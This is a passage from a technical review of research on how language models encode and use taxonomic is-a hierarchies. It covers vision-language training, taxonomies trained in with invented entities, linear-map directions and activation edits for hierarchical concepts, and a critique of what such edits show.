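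*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct example of models not using knowledge they have. The study used text-only tests to compare seven language models with versions trained further on images and text. The first test asked direct questions such as "Is it true that a cat is an animal?" A model got an item right only if it also rejected four wrong categories, so random guessing would succeed on one item in 32. Most of the models did well, and in six of the seven pairs the two models had similar scores.

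The other test described a scene in words and asked about a hypernym of something in it. For example, it might mention a dog on a surfboard and ask whether there are any mammals. The image-trained version did better in six of the seven pairs, yet the two versions arranged their concepts almost identically. Using Park and colleagues' method on the unembeddings, Qin and colleagues found that the two versions' concept similarities correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 in each pair, while both versions correlated with WordNet at about 0.4. Two models can thus have nearly the same structure but differ considerably in how well they use it.

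Qin and colleagues also looked inside one pair of Qwen2.5 models. In most layers, the image-trained model was more likely to be right when its vector for "dog" in the description was closer to the hypernym in the question than to the wrong categories. The link was weaker in the text-only model. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, which does not establish that the similarity produces the correct answers.

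Training a model on a new taxonomy gives better control. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight entities with nonsense names and arranged them in a tree with two branches at each of three levels. They trained Pythia and OLMo 2 models on text that included sentences giving entities in the same category the same nonsense properties, but never stated the tree. They also taught the models a further property of one entity and measured how strongly the models assigned it to that entity's nearest relative.

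In both Pythia-160M and OLMo 2 1B, the property spread more within the category than across categories. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training text, this difference disappeared. Clustering the entities' vectors recovered the whole tree in OLMo 2 1B and almost all of it in Pythia-160M. Eight items can form only 315 balanced trees of this shape, so a perfect match is less striking than it would be for a large taxonomy. However, neither model's vectors produced the tree before the new training.

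The experiment traces both the behaviour and the representation to the shared properties, but it does not show that the clustered vectors produce the behaviour. Larger models generalised less along the tree than smaller ones when all models received the same data. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise the individual facts faster, which makes categories less necessary.

Later models have therefore mostly overcome BERT's trouble with simple is-a questions, but they still apply is-a relations unevenly in longer texts and are biased toward similar things. These errors were found in models with at most 11 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so they are not good evidence of limits on language models in general.

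### Editing a concept in the vector

Observing behaviour alone cannot show which part of a vector the model relies on. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* therefore changes the vectors and observes which word the model predicts next. It tests two Llama and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on hierarchies of locations, persons, organisations, organisms and research topics. Locations are linked in the hierarchy by "part of" instead of "is a".

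For each domain and each level of the hierarchy, the method works as follows:

1. It takes the model's vector s for the child, such as "dolphin", from an earlier layer, and the vector o for its parent from a later one. In Llama 3.1 8B these are layers 12 and 21 of 32.
2. It approximates the model's own computation between them by a linear map, o ≈ Ws + b. The matrix W records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly, averaged over eight examples.
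3. It runs the map backwards from the parent's vector, v = W†(o − b), where W† is an approximate inverse of W limited to a small number of dimensions. After averaging and scaling to length 1, v is the direction for "has this parent".

The method assigns a new child to the parent whose v has the largest dot product with the child's vector. Training and test items come from separate branches of each hierarchy. For locations, the maps are trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. The method can place Osaka in Japan without training examples of Japanese cities because it can derive a direction for a parent from the parent's own vector.

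The intervention changes the child's last token at every layer:

new h = h + β‖h‖(v_new − v_old)

For example, in "Paris is part of", the edit subtracts the direction for France and adds the one for Germany. The factor ‖h‖ scales the change to the length of the vector, and β sets its strength. The edit succeeds if the model then gives Germany a higher probability than France, even if Germany isn't the most likely next word.

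The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first baseline is a linear classifier (a support vector machine), and the second averages the vectors of a parent's children. Because the classifier can't predict parents it has never seen, it was trained on some of the test data, which gave it an advantage.

| Domain | Accuracy: map | Classifier | Average | Successful edits: map | Classifier | Average |
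|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Persons | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The organisms are the closest to WordNet because they come from Park and colleagues' data, rearranged by biological rank. The map classified 72 percent of them correctly, and its edits flipped 57 percent, twice the share flipped by the classifier's edits. So a direction that separates categories well doesn't necessarily have much effect on the model. The map's directions probably have more effect because the map starts from the model's own computation, while the classifier uses any difference between the groups.

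The study kept only items the model had answered correctly in a multiple-choice test. This is reasonable for the edits, because a model can't use knowledge it doesn't have. But it means the accuracies can't be used to estimate how much of a taxonomy the model contains. For Llama 3.1 8B, the filter left 48 of the 87 groups at the middle level of the organism taxonomy, and 1,959 of the 4,464 most specific research topics.

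Research topics still had the lowest success rate after this filter. Between 12 and 19 percent of edits succeeded on the items that all four models had answered correctly. One reason may be that the boundaries between fields are partly conventional. For instance, the data places computer science under physical sciences, but the map placed it under social sciences. The wording of the prompt also matters. Llama 3.1 8B's success rate on research topics rose from about a third to 57 percent when plain sentences replaced multiple-choice questions.

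Using plain sentences as prompts also raised the success rate of Qwen3 14B's edits for organisms from 12 to 47 percent, so much of its apparent difference from the smaller models came from the prompt. The map classified organisms about as well in Qwen3 14B as in the smaller models. The paper suggests that Qwen3 14B may not encode the relevant information linearly, but the improvement with plain sentences weakens the evidence for this.

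### Separate subspaces for separate domains

The directions work best when W† keeps about 150 to 250 of the 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions in the models' vectors. These dimensions differ between domains. When the researchers trained a map on one domain and applied it to another, classification accuracy often stayed fairly high, but far fewer edits succeeded, and for some pairs of domains almost none did. The information that a map used to classify across domains therefore had little influence on the model's answers.

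The paper also argues that the separate subspaces have a similar internal shape. In plots, the concept vectors first group by branch, such as Africa or Asia, and then spread out by depth. To compare the shapes numerically, the researchers grew a ball around each concept vector and recorded the sizes at which the balls joined into groups or formed loops. The average distance between two domains' records was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a domain's record and the record for nouns from ordinary texts such as film reviews.

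The concept vectors in this comparison had been put through the inverse map and scaled to length 1, while the nouns' vectors came directly from the model. Some of the similarity between domains could come from the processing that the concept vectors share, which weakens the comparison. Concept vectors computed with shuffled parents would be a fairer baseline.

### What a successful edit proves

A successful edit shows that the later layers respond to the direction, but not that the model relies on it when processing ordinary text. Suppose the value along a category's direction stays between 0 and 1 in ordinary text, and the only later unit connected to it switches on above 5. The direction then has no effect on the model's normal output, but an edit that raises the value to 8 will switch the unit on and may change the answer.

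Editing every layer makes this a serious concern, because each layer passes on the earlier edits and the changes accumulate. If β were 0.1 and the two directions were perpendicular, each edit would add about 14 percent of the vector's length. Over 32 layers, the edits would add up to more than four times that length, unless later layers counteracted them.

An edit could also succeed sometimes just by damaging the vector. Before the edit, the model favours the correct parent in every test item. If the edit only destroyed the information about the child, the model would fall back on its general preference between the two parents, and the new parent might win about half the time. The success rate of 0.57 for organisms is close to that, so it is not impressive by itself.

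The baselines answer part of this objection. Under the same prompt, edits along the classifier's directions and the averages succeeded in only 28 and 18 percent of cases, so editing alone doesn't scramble the answers. With plain sentences, the map reached 0.80 and both baselines reached about 0.55, which damage could explain. The failures across domains also count against the objection, since those edits follow the same rule and use directions that still classify fairly well. Llama 3.1 8B is therefore probably responding to something specific in the map's directions. Testing random directions of the same length would be a more direct check.

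Two other interventions would test the model under conditions closer to normal use. Researchers could replace the dolphin's value along a direction with the value that a trout has in a real sentence, which keeps the edit within the range that normally occurs in the model. They could also remove the direction and test whether the model can still name the parent. If it can, the result would be inconclusive, because the model may still use the category through another copy of the information.

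Even a clean edit of the dolphin's category from "mammal" to "fish" changes only one link. If the model uses a hierarchy, the edit should also change what the dolphin inherits, such as whether it has gills, and leave unrelated facts alone. Rodriguez and colleagues come closest to testing inheritance inside a model. They searched for a subspace in which swapping values between prompts changes whether a model extends an invented property from a category to a possible member. The subspaces they found contained information about both taxonomic membership and similarity, which they concluded are entangled. When these models extend a property from dogs to corgis, they apparently rely on both the is-a link and the resemblance between them.
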